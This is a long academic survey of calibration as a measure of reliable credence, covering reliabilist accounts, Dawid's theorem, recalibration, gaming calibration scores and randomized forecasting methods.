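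One could blame the absurd result on reliabilism rather than on the Brier score. Dunn replies that this would refute reliabilism too easily. The usual objections to reliabilism concern people who have no idea whether their processes are reliable, or cases where it is unclear which process is at work. Neither problem arises here if we stipulate that the birdwatcher understands all three processes perfectly.

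One could also accept the result. Reliabilists already say that people in bad enough circumstances have few justified beliefs, and perhaps anyone looking at red patches is in such circumstances. But while full beliefs differ only in how often they are true, credences also differ in strength, so a person with weak evidence can respond correctly by having a weaker credence.

The bird case is a convincing objection to ranking processes by their average Brier scores, but it does not show that reliability has nothing to do with accuracy. The cardinal process scores badly because red patches are poor evidence, and no choice of credence could bring its score below 0.21. The last column of the table gives each process's Brier score minus the best score available from the same patches. Someone who cares only about accuracy can therefore agree with Dunn's ranking by comparing how far each process falls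 short of the best score its evidence allows.

### Accidental calibration

Dunn's positive proposal has a precedent in Frank Ramsey, who suggested in an essay published in 1931 that we judge a habit of forming opinions by comparing the degree of belief it produces with how often it leads to the truth. To apply this idea, Dunn calculates Murphy's miscalibration term for the propositions to which a process assigns credences. The calculation includes both the credences the process actually produced and those it would have produced in nearby situations, meaning ones that could easily have arisen.

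If we ignored nearby situations, a method could count as reliable through luck alone. Dunn imagines a professor who each day lies to every odd-numbered student who asks a question and tells the truth to every even-numbered one. Jane has always happened to be even-numbered. All the beliefs she has formed this way are true, but she could easily have arrived one place earlier in the queue, so asking this professor is not a reliable way to form beliefs. When we consider nearby situations, we keep Jane's method and the professor's habit fixed and vary her place in the queue. Dunn admits that the line between accidental and non-accidental patterns is vague.

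The nearby cases also help answer an objection from Goldman, who considered and rejected a calibration account in *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986). Suppose 70 percent of the propositions on which Lisa has an opinion are true. She can become perfectly calibrated by giving each one a credence of 0.7, but Goldman thought it clearly wrong to call her perfectly reliable. Dunn replies that if the 70 percent is a coincidence, the percentage will change as Lisa forms new opinions and drops old ones, and her credences will no longer match it.

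This reply doesn't cover every case. Suppose that whenever Lisa has an opinion on a proposition, she also has one on its negation. Exactly half of the propositions are then true in every possible situation, so if she gives each a credence of 0.5, her calibration doesn't depend on luck. Dunn accepts that Lisa would be perfectly reliable. Similarly, someone who sees a tiger charging and believes only that there either is or isn't a tiger is in danger, but the belief is still reliable because it cannot be false.

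Goldman's own position changed over time. According to Dunn, Goldman measured credences by their closeness to the truth, using absolute error, in several works published between 1991 and 2010, and showed some sympathy for calibration in a 2012 book. Tang adds that in 2011 Goldman proposed a mixed theory, in which a justified credence must also fit the person's evidence.

### Refinement and power

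Dunn has to explain why people often prefer one calibrated process to another. In one example, 100 patients each have a swollen finger, and 70 of the fingers are broken. One diagnostic process uses only the swelling and assigns a credence of 0.7 that each finger is broken. Another also uses pain. It assigns 0.5 to the 50 patients with little pain, of whom 25 have broken fingers, and 0.9 to the 50 with a lot of pain, of whom 45 do. If these frequencies are not accidental, both processes are perfectly calibrated, but any doctor would prefer the one that uses pain.

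People sometimes prefer the less calibrated process. Suppose a burglar alarm responds to a certain sound with a credence of 0.6 that there is a burglar. If there is one 60 percent of the time, the alarm is perfectly calibrated. A second alarm responds to a certain shadow with a credence of 0.96, and there is a burglar 95 percent of the time. Its miscalibration term is 0.0001, so it is slightly less reliable on Dunn's account. Most people would still buy the second alarm, provided that both catch about the same share of burglars.

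Dunn accepts these preferences but attributes them to a different merit, refinement. The diagnostic process that uses pain separates broken fingers from unbroken ones better than the process that uses swelling alone, with a refinement score of 0.17 against 0.21 (lower is better). Dunn suggests that refinement may correspond to what Goldman called the power of a process, its capacity to give true answers to a large share of the questions one wants answered. The match is only partial, because a process can leave us uninformed either by answering few questions or by answering many with credences near one half, and the refinement score measures only the second.

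If the full beliefs "this finger is broken or jammed" and "this finger is broken" each turn out true 90 percent of the time, they are equally reliable, although a doctor learns more from the second. Dunn likewise treats the two calibrated diagnostic processes as equally reliable, even though one is more informative.

A harder case is a doctor who can use either process but relies on swelling alone, despite knowing how much pain the patient is in. Dunn says this doctor would be more justified in using the process that also considers pain, since it uses all the same evidence and more. The account of justification then needs something besides calibration, even if the account of reliability does not.

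### Matching credences to evidence

Tang builds the missing part into the definition. A calibrated process can ignore relevant evidence, as a base-rate forecaster does, and a credence of 0.2 in rain that was justified this morning may stop being justified when strong signs of rain appear. Tang therefore starts from the ground of a credence, which is the mental state, such as a memory or a visual experience, on which the person bases it. Suppose you have a credence of x in a proposition X, based on a ground g. For Tang it is justified if

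$$P(X\mid g)\approx x$$

and if the probability stays approximately equal to x on every more inclusive ground that you have. P is an objective probability, which Tang understands as how often propositions like X would be true in a long run of hypothetical cases with grounds like g.

The probability that a credence should match has to be conditional on the ground for that credence. Suppose Jack tells you something about the past, and you know that 60 percent of what he says is true. A credence of 0.6 in his claim seems justified, and it matches how often he is right. But on some views of chance, it couldn't match the chance that his claim is true, because anything already settled has a chance of 0 or 1.

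Pettigrew (2018), in *What is justified credence?*, illustrates the condition about more inclusive grounds with an urn of 100 numbered balls. Half of them are white, but you don't know which ones. You draw ball 73 and see that it is white, but you base your credence that it is white only on its number, and so set it at 0.5. This matches the probability given the number, but the probability given everything you saw is close to 1, so Tang's account counts your credence as unjustified.

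Pettigrew thinks Tang's condition counts too many credences as unjustified. Two people know that someone has rolled a fair die, and for that reason alone each has a credence of 0.5 that it landed on an even number. One of them is then told that the number is 2 or 3. The other is told separately that it is less than 4 and that it is greater than 1. Both now know that the number is 2 or 3, and given all their information the probability of an even number is still one half. But given only that the number is less than 4, the probability is one third. Tang's condition therefore makes only the second person's credence unjustified, though it is hard to see why receiving the same information in two parts should matter.

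Pettigrew's solution is to ask two questions. Does a credence match the probability given the ground on which the person actually based it (doxastic justification)? And does it match the probability given all the person's evidence (propositional justification)? For the person with the urn and the doctor who ignores pain, the answer is yes to the first question and no to the second. For both people in the die case, both answers are yes. Separating the questions explains why the doctor's credence can seem both well formed and wrong to have.

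### The generality problem

Every account that assesses processes has to say which process produced a given credence. Suppose the doctor sees a swollen and very painful finger and has a credence of 0.7 that it is broken. We can accurately describe the process as responding to swollen fingers with a credence of 0.7, in which case it is perfectly calibrated. We can also accurately describe it as responding to swollen and very painful fingers with that credence, in which case it is badly miscalibrated, because 90 percent of such fingers are broken.

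Philosophers call this the generality problem. It also affects reliabilism about full belief, but it is more troublesome for credences. A full belief remains reliably formed under any description that keeps the share of true beliefs high, whereas a credence of 0.7 stops being calibrated once a new description moves the frequency noticeably above or below 70 percent.

Tang borrows a reply from the philosopher William Alston, who held that the psychological mechanism determines the right description. For example, Ida hears her biology teacher say that Darwin was born in 1809, and forms a credence of 0.9 that this is true. Her response could be described as "believing a human being", "believing a teacher" or "believing a biology teacher with a low voice", among other things. If her mechanism responds to anything this teacher says about Darwin, in any tone of voice, then those are the cases to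 count. The reply works only if there is always one definite mechanism, which Alston assumed without fully defending. Tang doesn't claim to have solved the problem, and points out that all reliabilists share it.

Pettigrew instead adapts a solution from Juan Comesaña. Two people can have the same evidence and belief when only one of them is justified, because the other believes out of wishful thinking. Any theory of justification therefore needs an account of what a belief is based on, and reliabilists can use that account to define the process. For Ida, the process would be "forming a credence of 0.9 in this proposition on this ground".

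Pettigrew concludes that, with processes defined this way, the same credences are justified on Dunn's account as on Tang's. Each process produces only one credence, x, in one proposition, X. Its calibration depends on the nearby situations in which the person has the ground g. On Tang's understanding of probability, P(X | g) is the share of those situations in which X is true. The process is therefore calibrated exactly when x is close to P(X | g), which is also Tang's requirement for the ground on which the person based the credence.

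The agreement is less secure for events that can happen only once. Darwin's birth in 1809 either happened or didn't, so its frequency across cases with the same ground is 1 or 0, and a credence of 0.9 in it would never be calibrated. Tang avoids this by also counting other propositions, such as everything else Ida's teacher says about Darwin. But then someone has to decide which propositions are similar enough to count, which brings back the generality problem.

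### The connection problem

Pettigrew thinks neither Dunn nor Tang has explained why we should want the credences they pick out, even if those are the right ones. A credence could match many quantities, including the share of people with the same evidence who have any opinion on the matter, but nobody thinks we should try to match that. The connection problem, as Pettigrew calls it, is to explain why we should try to match the frequency of truth instead.

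One could answer that calibration is valuable in itself. Pettigrew thinks it is too easy to achieve for that, since anyone who has a credence in the negation of every proposition they consider can be calibrated by setting all their credences to 0.5. Someone with a credence of 0.99 in a single true proposition and 0.01 in its negation is almost exactly right about both, but is less well calibrated than someone with a credence of 0.5 in each.

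Pettigrew starts instead from the assumption that credences are better the closer they are to the truth. On this account, a credence in X based on ground g is justified if no other credence based on g has noticeably better expected accuracy. With the Brier score, or any other continuous and strictly proper score, the credence with the best expected accuracy is P(X | g). The justified credences are therefore those that match P(X | g), as Dunn and Tang said, but they are justified by their expected accuracy.

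The same reasoning covers full belief, but it gives a threshold instead of the match it gives for credences. Suppose a true belief is worth R, a false one is worth −W, and suspending judgement is worth nothing. If X has probability p, believing X has an expected value of pR − (1 − p)W, which is positive when p is greater than W/(R + W). If a false belief is three times as bad as a true one is good, one should believe only what is more than 75 percent likely.

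This solution also handles the bird examples. The cardinal process cannot be faulted because no other response to a red patch has a lower (better) expected score than 0.21. The distorted jay process is at fault because a credence of 0.95 would have had an expected score of 0.0475 instead of 0.17. Tang had considered a similar repair, which compares each process only with the alternatives available to the person, but doubted that anyone could define "available" without being too strict or too lenient. Pettigrew defines the available alternatives as the other credences the person could base on the same ground.

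So Dunn is right that average accuracy is a bad measure of reliability, but Pettigrew can still be right that accuracy is the reason to want calibrated processes. Dunn allows for this, suggesting that reliability might be a means of getting closer to the truth. Pettigrew's explanation assumes that closeness to the truth is what makes a credence good, though, and some philosophers have thought that calibration is what makes it good.

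### Calibration as a measure of accuracy

Bas van Fraassen (1983) and Abner Shimony (1988) used calibration to defend the view that rational credences must obey the laws of probability. Mahtani (2014) explains in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'* that van Fraassen's argument starts from the idea that calibration is a good feature for a person's credences to have. Van Fraassen held that a credence succeeds by matching the frequency of truth among similar propositions, just as a full belief succeeds by being true. Both philosophers argued that people whose credences break the laws of probability are less well calibrated than they could be.

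Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, shares their aim but rejects their measure. One of his objections is that their proofs need strong assumptions. Van Fraassen assumes that, for any proposition, we can find as many similar but logically independent propositions as we like, all with the same credence, so that the frequency of truth among them can take a suitable value. Joyce sees no reason why rational credences must meet this condition.

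The more serious complaint is that calibration does not measure accuracy. Joyce considers four propositions, of which the first two are true and the other two false, and three people with different credences in them. (The Brier scores in the last row follow from the credences.)

| Proposition | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (true) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Second (true) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
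| Third (false) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fourth (false) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Miscalibration term | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.13 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.13 |

Person 2 is closer to the truth than Person 1 about every proposition, and is less well calibrated.

Person 3 has strong evidence for the first two of four propositions, then learns that exactly two of the four are true, but not which. The sensible response is to keep the two high credences and lower the other two almost to zero. But the way to guarantee perfect calibration is to ignore the evidence and lower the high credences to 0.5. Joyce rules this out by requiring that accuracy improve whenever one credence moves closer to the truth and the others stay the same. Calibration violates this requirement because changing a credence also moves the proposition into a different group, which alters the frequencies in both the old group and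 the new one.

Joyce then uses measures of accuracy that meet this requirement and several others, such as the Brier score, to derive the result that van Fraassen and Shimony wanted. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in a proposition and 0.2 in its negation breaks the laws of probability, since the two should add up to 1. Their average Brier penalty is 0.10 if the proposition is true and 0.50 if it is false. With credences of 0.7 and 0.3, it would be 0.09 or 0.49, which is lower in both cases.

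These objections don't refute Dunn's definition. Dunn agrees that calibration and accuracy are different, and uses calibration to assess a process over many possible cases, while Joyce's table concerns a particular set of credences. But the objections do rule out one solution to the connection problem, that calibrated credences are good because being calibrated is what makes a credence right.

### Splitting the difference with a peer

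The choice of measure can also affect what people should believe. Suppose you find that someone whose judgement is as good as yours has a different credence. You could move to the average of the two, which philosophers call the Equal Weight rule, or keep your own, which they call Staying the Course. *Calibrated probabilities and the epistemology of disagreement* (Lam 2013) compares the two rules using each measure of reliability. Averaging generally makes you less reliable than keeping your own credence if reliability is measured by calibration, but always makes you more reliable if it is measured by the Brier score.

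A short calculation shows why the Brier score favours averaging. If the two credences are a and b and the outcome is y,

$$\left(\frac{a+b}{2}-y\right)^2=\frac{(a-y)^2+(b-y)^2}{2}-\frac{(a-b)^2}{4}$$

When two people give different probabilities for an event, the average of their probabilities has a smaller squared error than the mean of their two squared errors, whatever the outcome. So if two people have the same Brier score but sometimes disagree, averaging their probabilities gives a better score than either person's.

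A theorem about combining forecasts suggests why calibration gives the opposite result. In *Combining probability forecasts*, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) report that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if more than one of them gets weight. In an invented example of this, two forecasters each put the chance of rain at either 80 or 20 percent on each of 100 days, 50 of which are wet.

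| Forecasts | Days | Wet days | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 80% | 34 | 32 | 80% |
| They disagree | 32 | 16 | 50% |
| Both say 20% | 34 | 2 | 20% |

Suppose each forecaster says 80 percent on half of the days when they disagree, and is right on half of those. Each then says 80 percent on 50 days in total, 40 of them wet, and is perfectly calibrated. If one forecaster starts averaging the two forecasts, that person's Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.13, but the miscalibration term rises from 0 to 0.014.

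All the new miscalibration is on days when the forecasters agree, even though splitting the difference doesn't change those forecasts. The new forecast of 50 percent is exactly right for the days when they disagree. Those days used to be in the groups labelled 80 and 20 percent, and without them the remaining days labelled 80 percent are wet 94 percent of the time. The forecaster has become less well calibrated by correcting some forecasts and leaving the rest alone, which is the regrouping effect that Joyce objected to.

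Tang's account gives the forecaster better advice than keeping one's own forecast, because another person's opinion is part of one's evidence. Someone who has heard both forecasts should say 94 percent when both are 80, 50 when they disagree, and 6 when both are 20. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of about 0.12, so they beat both rules on both measures. But making them requires knowing how often it rains after each combination of forecasts, which people who disagree rarely know.

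Who counts as a peer also depends on the measure. Lam found that peers are common when judged by calibration and much rarer when judged by the Brier score. If equal calibration is enough to make people peers, the base-rate forecaster is the peer of every perfectly calibrated expert, which is a good reason not to choose advisers by calibration alone.

### Disputes about the word "reliable"

Some of these disagreements are only about words. Dunn and the doctor agree that the two diagnostic processes are equally calibrated, that the one using pain is more refined, and that doctors should use that one. They could disagree only about whether to call it more reliable. Similarly, Goldman and Dunn could agree that Lisa's credences, which are all 0.5, are calibrated and useless, but still disagree about what to call the quality she lacks.

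Dunn has a reason for keeping the narrow meaning. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory in which evidence can itself be uncertain, so that a glimpse of an object might make it only 70 percent likely to be square. Such a theory needs a way to identify which experiences provide evidence, and one answer is that they must come from reliable processes. If "reliable" also meant "informative", a well-calibrated way of recognising shapes might fail to provide evidence merely because it seldom produced high credences. This is a good argument for having a separate word for calibration, but that word could simply be "calibration".

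Other disagreements would remain whatever terms we used. Van Fraassen and Joyce disagree about what makes a credence successful, and on Joyce's view a person may have to make their calibration worse to respond properly to evidence. Lam's two rules give different credences for someone who has just met a peer who disagrees. A doctor who notices that a swollen finger is very painful has to choose between credences of 0.7 and 0.9, however we describe the two processes. Dunn would have the doctor use the more informative process, and Tang's and Pettigrew's conditions on total evidence also support 0.9. None of the three thinks that a credence is beyond criticism just because a calibrated process produced it.

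## What a calibrated track record shows

Dunn's account of reliability covers the forecasts a process would make in nearby situations as well as those it actually made, but people deciding whether to trust a forecaster can usually see only the actual forecasts and their outcomes. A long calibrated record suggests that the forecaster knows something, though perhaps not much, as the base-rate forecaster shows. The stronger reasons to doubt a track record are that some reasonable forecasters are bound to look miscalibrated and that a forecaster who knows nothing can make sure of looking calibrated.

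### Dawid's theorem

Dawid (1982) asked in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* what forecasters should expect of their own calibration. His forecaster is coherent (the stated probabilities obey the laws of probability) and gets feedback (each day's weather becomes known before the next forecast). Each forecast is the forecaster's probability of rain given everything known by then.

Someone now tests the forecaster on a selection of days. The tester may use any rule that settles whether a day counts before anyone knows its weather. The rule could pick the days with forecasts near 70 percent, or every Monday, or every day that follows a wet one. Write ȳₙ for the frequency of rain on the first n days selected and x̄ₙ for the average forecast on them. Dawid proves that the forecaster must give probability 1 to the following: if the selection never ends, then

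$$\bar y_n-\bar x_n\to 0$$

Coherent forecasters are certain that, in the long run, rain will fall on about 70 percent of the days when they put its chance near 70 percent. The same goes for every other probability they keep using.

The proof treats forecasting errors as fair bets. Let d_m be the outcome minus the forecast on the m-th selected day. Because the forecast is the forecaster's own probability of rain, the forecaster expects d_m to be zero on average, whatever has happened before. Now divide each error by its position in the selection and keep a running total:

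$$U_n=d_1+\frac{d_2}{2}+\frac{d_3}{3}+\dots+\frac{d_n}{n}$$

The expected change in this total is always zero, which makes it a martingale, the mathematical model of a gambler's fortune in a fair game. No single error has a variance above 1/4, so the variance of the total never exceeds

$$\frac14\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots\right)=\frac{\pi^2}{24}\approx0.41$$

A martingale with bounded variance converges to a finite limit with probability 1. Kronecker's lemma then implies that the average error, ȳₙ − x̄ₙ, converges to zero.

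The proof does not require the forecaster's opinions to be sensible. In a comment on Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane described a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, and so is certain of being calibrated, though Kadane would expect one of their forecasts to be wrong within a few days.

In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), Teddy Seidenfeld concluded that long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent forecaster to another when both get feedback, because each is almost sure of being calibrated. His conclusion holds for calibration as a standard that forecasters set themselves, since a coherent forecaster already expects to meet it. But an actual record can still be useful to other people. For example, Kadane can watch the odd-and-even forecaster fail within a week, however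 confident that forecaster was beforehand.

### Dawid's doubts about coherence

Dawid found the theorem troubling. Real forecasters are rarely well calibrated, and a sensible one would admit that their own record might prove poorly calibrated, but a coherent one has to give that possibility zero probability.

Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that she thinks the day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below, and that on 80 of the first 100 days the maximum is above it. By her own probabilities, this is like tossing a fair coin 100 times independently and getting 80 heads, and the chance of 80 or more heads is less than one in a billion. Yet she cannot coherently respond by raising tomorrow's figure, because that figure already takes all the earlier misses into account.

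Dawid held that we should give probability zero only to events we can safely ignore, such as a dart hitting one exact point on a board, and miscalibration is not one of them. He wrote that his confidence in the universal applicability of the theory of coherence was "shaken". He thought forecasters should treat their own opinions like a computer system for medical diagnosis, which its users modify or discard once its predictions clearly conflict with what happens. He accepted that revising opinions this way is incoherent and does not guarantee better calibration.

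Kadane accepted the theorem but rejected the lesson drawn from it. No human being could have the probabilities the theorem assumes, because that would require foreseeing every possible observation and new meteorological theory and deciding in advance how to respond to each. A forecaster who had done this would already have decided how to react to 80 misses in 100, and would have no reason to change the plan now. Kadane added that no finite run of misses can contradict a claim about the infinite long run. *The calibration question* replies more mildly that people may attribute a bad record to luck but must weigh this against their sense of how inadequate their own knowledge is.

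Kadane's reply preserves coherence as an ideal, but it still allows most of what Dawid wanted in practice. Actual forecasters have made no such plan, so a bad record can reveal something they had not allowed for.

Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, extends the charge of overconfidence. Any method that issues one definite forecast a day will be miscalibrated for some sequence of weather. If it snows on exactly the days when the forecast chance of snow is below 50 percent, the low forecasts are too low and the high ones too high.

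Belot proves that failures of this kind are typical, in a sense used in topology. He imagines two players who take turns extending the sequence of weather, each by as many days as they like. One of them, the spoiler, wants to ruin the forecaster's record. On every turn, the spoiler can play against the forecasts until the average gap between forecast and outcome reaches at least 0.25 on either the low-forecast or the high-forecast days. The other player can never prevent this, so the record never settles. Belot concludes that this view of rationality requires us to be certain of succeeding at something even when we know that success is rare among the possibilities.

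How worrying this is depends on whether topology gives the right sense of "rare". By the same standard, it is rare for the proportion of heads in an endless series of coin tosses to settle at one half, or anywhere else, because someone choosing the outcomes could keep pushing it up and down. Few people would take that as a reason to stop expecting it to settle.

Dawid later took a more moderate view. *On Individual Risk* (2014) treats overall calibration as a minimal "sanity check". Failing it discredits all of a forecaster's probabilities, but passing it shows little, since even a forecaster who always gives the base rate passes. The claim about failure depends on feedback, though, because without it forecasters can fail badly despite having done nothing wrong.

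### Forecasts that stand or fall together

Suppose a coin is either two-headed or two-tailed, with equal probability, and you have to give your probability of heads for each of the next 100 tosses before seeing any of them. The right answer is 50 percent every time. The coin will land heads either 100 times or not at all, so your miscalibration term will be 0.25, the highest possible for someone who only says 50 percent. You know this before the first toss, but 50 percent is still the right answer.

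Rewording the questions changes the result, even though your opinion of the coin stays the same. If the person asks about heads on the odd-numbered tosses and tails on the even-numbered ones, you should again say 50 percent each time. Exactly 50 of the 100 propositions will now be true, so you are sure to be perfectly calibrated.

Feedback nearly removes the difficulty. After one toss you know which coin it is, so you can correctly forecast 0 or 100 percent for the other 99 tosses, and the miscalibration term drops from 0.25 to 0.0025.

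Many real sets of forecasts lie between these extremes. If an election forecaster gives a party a 70 percent chance in each of 50 close seats, the party may win almost all of them or lose most of them, because the same polling error affects every seat. The 50 results are closer to one observation than to 50, so a good or poor calibration curve is only weak evidence for or against the forecaster. Seidenfeld called surveys that produce calibration curves useless for recalibration unless one considers how the questions are connected.

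### Recalibration and coherence

Forecasters who find they are miscalibrated may want to correct all their probabilities at once. Suppose that events a forecaster gave an 80 percent chance happened 70 percent of the time, and events given a 20 percent chance happened 30 percent of the time. The forecaster decides to say 70 instead of 80 and 30 instead of 20. This works for rain tomorrow, since the chances of rain and no rain still add up to 100 percent. But if the forecaster gives each of five election candidates a 20 percent chance of winning, the corrected chances add up to 150 percent.

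Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, prove that every correction of this kind runs into the same trouble. Let f(p) be the probability that replaces p, and take n equally likely events of which exactly one will happen. Each has probability 1/n, and the corrected probabilities must still add up to 1, so

$$n\,f(1/n)=1,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad f(1/n)=1/n$$

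The event that one of some k of them happens has probability k/n, and its corrected probability must be the sum of theirs:

$$f(k/n)=k\,f(1/n)=k/n$$

If the forecaster thinks that even one quantity has a continuous distribution, we can divide its range into n equally likely parts, for any n we like. A coherent forecaster who applies one rule to every probability therefore cannot change any of them without becoming incoherent.

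The proof applies only to corrections that depend on the stated number alone. A forecaster who overstates the chance of rain can still lower all the rain forecasts and raise the dry ones to match. The earlier correction of forecaster C also depended on whether the forecast was for rain or a dry day. It turned a 100 percent chance of rain into 80 percent, but a 100 percent chance of a dry day into 95 percent.

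Correcting people's probabilities using their track record also assumes that the original probabilities are coherent, and often they are not. Correcting incoherent probabilities might improve them, but Kadane and Fischhoff warn that it could also make them worse. People tend to be overconfident on sets of hard questions, where they get perhaps 60 percent right, and underconfident on easier sets, where they get 80 percent right. This is plausibly because they expect to get about 70 percent right and don't adjust enough for difficulty. A correction learned from the hard questions would then lower their probabilities on the easy ones, which were already too low. Kadane and Fischhoff recommend helping people give better-calibrated probabilities in the first place, through prompt, unambiguous feedback and incentives to be candid.

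Dawid identified another problem for people who recalibrate their own forecasts day by day. If my 30 percent already takes my record into account and I replace it with 20 percent because of that record, I have given one event two probabilities on the same evidence. Other people can recalibrate my forecasts without incoherence, because they can treat my "30 percent" as evidence, like a barometer reading, and respond to it with a probability of 20 percent.

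### Improving a record by misreporting

Rewarding people for calibration does not give them an incentive to be candid. Suppose a forecaster has forecast a 50 percent chance of rain on 100 days, and it rained on 47 of them. The forecaster knows it will rain tomorrow, but forecasting 50 percent again would bring the share of rainy days among those forecasts closer to 50 percent.

| Forecast for tomorrow | Wet days among those given 50% | Miscalibration term | Brier score |
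|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 47 of 100 | 0.00089 | 0.248 |
| 50% | 48 of 101 | 0.00061 | 0.250 |

Suppose a forecaster gave a 50 percent chance of rain on 100 days, and it rained on 47 of them. The forecaster then knows that it will rain on each of six more days. Forecasting 100 percent on those days would be exactly right, but it would leave the earlier shortfall in place. Saying 50 percent hides what the forecaster knows, yet it brings the record to 53 wet days out of 106, which is perfect calibration. The Brier score would be worse than with the honest forecasts, as it should be.

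A calibration score is therefore improper over any finite period. Seidenfeld described how it tempts forecasters to pretend to ignore some of their evidence, since the frequency of rain over a large class of days is easier to match than the weather on one particular day. Dawid doubted that such cheating could achieve much, because a tester can choose other sets of days. Suppose a forecaster is certain of rain because a radar image shows it approaching, but forecasts 50 percent. A tester who picked out the days with such images would find that it rained on all of them. But this check works only if the tester thinks to select those days, and an ordinary calibration curve does not separate them.

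### Calibration without knowledge

The same balancing works for forecasters who know nothing. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, prove that a forecaster who can randomise can get as close to perfect calibration as they like on any sequence of events. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, many journals rejected the paper without review on the ground that the result "cannot be true". It was published seven years after the technical report.

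The forecaster would lose to Belot's malicious weather if they didn't randomise. Randomising helps because the weather must be settled before anyone knows which probability the forecaster will draw.

The simplest known method comes from Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*. The forecaster uses a fixed set of figures, such as 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent, and keeps a tally for each:

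$$G(x)=\text{wet days when the forecast was }x\;-\;x\cdot(\text{all days when the forecast was }x)$$

A positive tally means it rained more often than the forecasts implied. If some figure has a tally of zero, the forecaster announces that figure. If no tally is zero, there must be a figure with a positive tally directly below one with a negative tally, because the tally for 0 percent can never be negative and the tally for 100 percent can never be positive. The forecaster picks one of these two figures at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their tallies.

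Suppose 22 of the 50 days given a 40 percent chance of rain were wet, 2 more than forecast (a tally of +2), and 17 of the 40 days given 50 percent were wet, 3 fewer than forecast (a tally of −3). The forecaster then says 40 percent with probability 3/5 and 50 percent with probability 2/5. If it rains, a forecast of 40 percent makes the record worse and a forecast of 50 percent makes it better. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed.

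To see how nearly they cancel, measure the whole record by the sum of the squared tallies. One more day changes this sum by about twice G(x)(y − x), where y is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. The expected value of G(x)(y − x) is

$$\text{rain:}\quad \tfrac35(2)(0.6)+\tfrac25(-3)(0.5)=0.12$$

$$\text{dry:}\quad \tfrac35(2)(-0.4)+\tfrac25(-3)(-0.5)=0.12$$

Rain and dry weather do the same small expected damage, 0.12. If the forecaster had simply said 40 percent, rain would have done damage of 1.2, and if they had said 50 percent, a dry day would have done damage of 1.5. The 0.12 is proportional to the distance between neighbouring figures, so using more closely spaced figures reduces it. Foster and Hart suggest that "backcasting" would be a better name for this than forecasting, since the forecaster looks only at past errors and makes no prediction.

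Hart's proof shows why such a method must exist. If you knew how the weather would be chosen, including any randomness in the choice, you could be calibrated by announcing the probability of rain each day. So every way of choosing the weather has a good reply. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that, in a finite game where both sides may randomise, if each of the opponent's strategies has a good reply, then some single strategy does as well against all of them.

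The proof also shows that, with N different figures, N³ days are enough to bring the expected average gap between forecast and frequency down to 1/N. That is 1,000 days for a gap of 10 percentage points, 8,000 days (about 22 years) for 5 points and a million days for 1 point. These numbers cover even the weather that is hardest to forecast, and ordinary weather may require far fewer days.

The method also works only if the draw stays secret until the weather is settled, since anyone who could see the figure first could defeat it. Foster and Hart propose a slightly looser standard, continuous calibration, which pools forecasts that are nearly equal. They show that a forecaster can meet it without randomising, even if everyone knows each forecast in advance.

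Good calibration is therefore less impressive than it looks. Foster and Hart mention the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, which by 2019 had given about a 10 percent chance to 107,962 events, of which 9 percent happened. They suggest that calibration is easy enough to achieve that we should not be surprised by it. They do not suggest that the site's forecasters were deliberately balancing their errors.

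A forecaster can produce a calibrated record without knowledge, so we cannot tell from calibration alone whether a forecaster had any. We also have to look at how much the forecasts varied. If a forecaster says 5 percent on half of all days and 95 percent on the rest, and is calibrated, the record has high resolution. Balancing past errors cannot guarantee such a record, and on tosses of a fair coin nobody could achieve one over a long period except by extraordinary luck.

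### Gaining calibration without losing resolution

Experts who adopted Foster and Vohra's method would have to ignore what they know about the weather. "Calibeating" avoids this by lowering an expert's Brier score by at least the score's miscalibration term. The day-by-day correction described earlier achieves this reduction, but the corrected forecasts may still be miscalibrated, in which case someone else could improve on them in the same way.

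Foster and Hart also prove that one can calibeat an expert with forecasts that are themselves calibrated. One way is to sort the days by the expert's forecast and run the balancing method separately within each group. In every group, each new forecast comes to match the frequency of rain on the days that received it, so the new forecasts are calibrated overall. They also keep the expert's groups separate or divide them further, which cannot raise the average variance within groups. The new Brier score is therefore at most the expert's refinement score plus an error that shrinks as the forecasts use a finer scale.

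*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) examines how much these results depend on using the Brier score. If the miscalibration term goes to zero under the Brier score, it also does so under every other bounded proper score. But a forecaster can calibeat another under the Brier score without doing so under every bounded proper score, as forecasters B and D from the earlier comparison illustrate. D's Brier score of 0.12 equals B's refinement score, so D calibeats B. But D's accuracy, which is also a bounded proper score, is 80 percent, compared with 84 percent for B. Sorting the days by both sets of forecasts at once, as in the method just described, ensures calibeating under all bounded proper scores together.

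### Measures that reward honesty

Proper scores reward honesty, but they measure other things besides calibration, so even the best possible forecasts of coin tosses never bring the Brier score down to zero. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) looked for a measure without this defect. They wanted it to be complete, so that the average penalty for correct probabilities goes to zero, and sound, so that the average penalty for wrong ones does not. They also wanted it to be truthful, meaning that forecasters who know the true probabilities expect to do best by stating them.

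None of the existing measures they examined had all three. ECE fails on truthfulness, which they show with a repeating three-day cycle. The first day has a 50 percent chance of rain, the second is certain to be dry, and the third is certain to be wet. An honest forecaster says 50, 0 and 100 percent. A strategic forecaster also says 50 percent on the first day. If it rains, they say 50 percent again on the second day, and if it doesn't, they say it again on the third. Each cycle then contains two forecasts of 50 percent, exactly one of which is followed by rain.

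| Over 300 days | Honest | Strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ECE | 0.013 | 0 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.083 | 0.167 |

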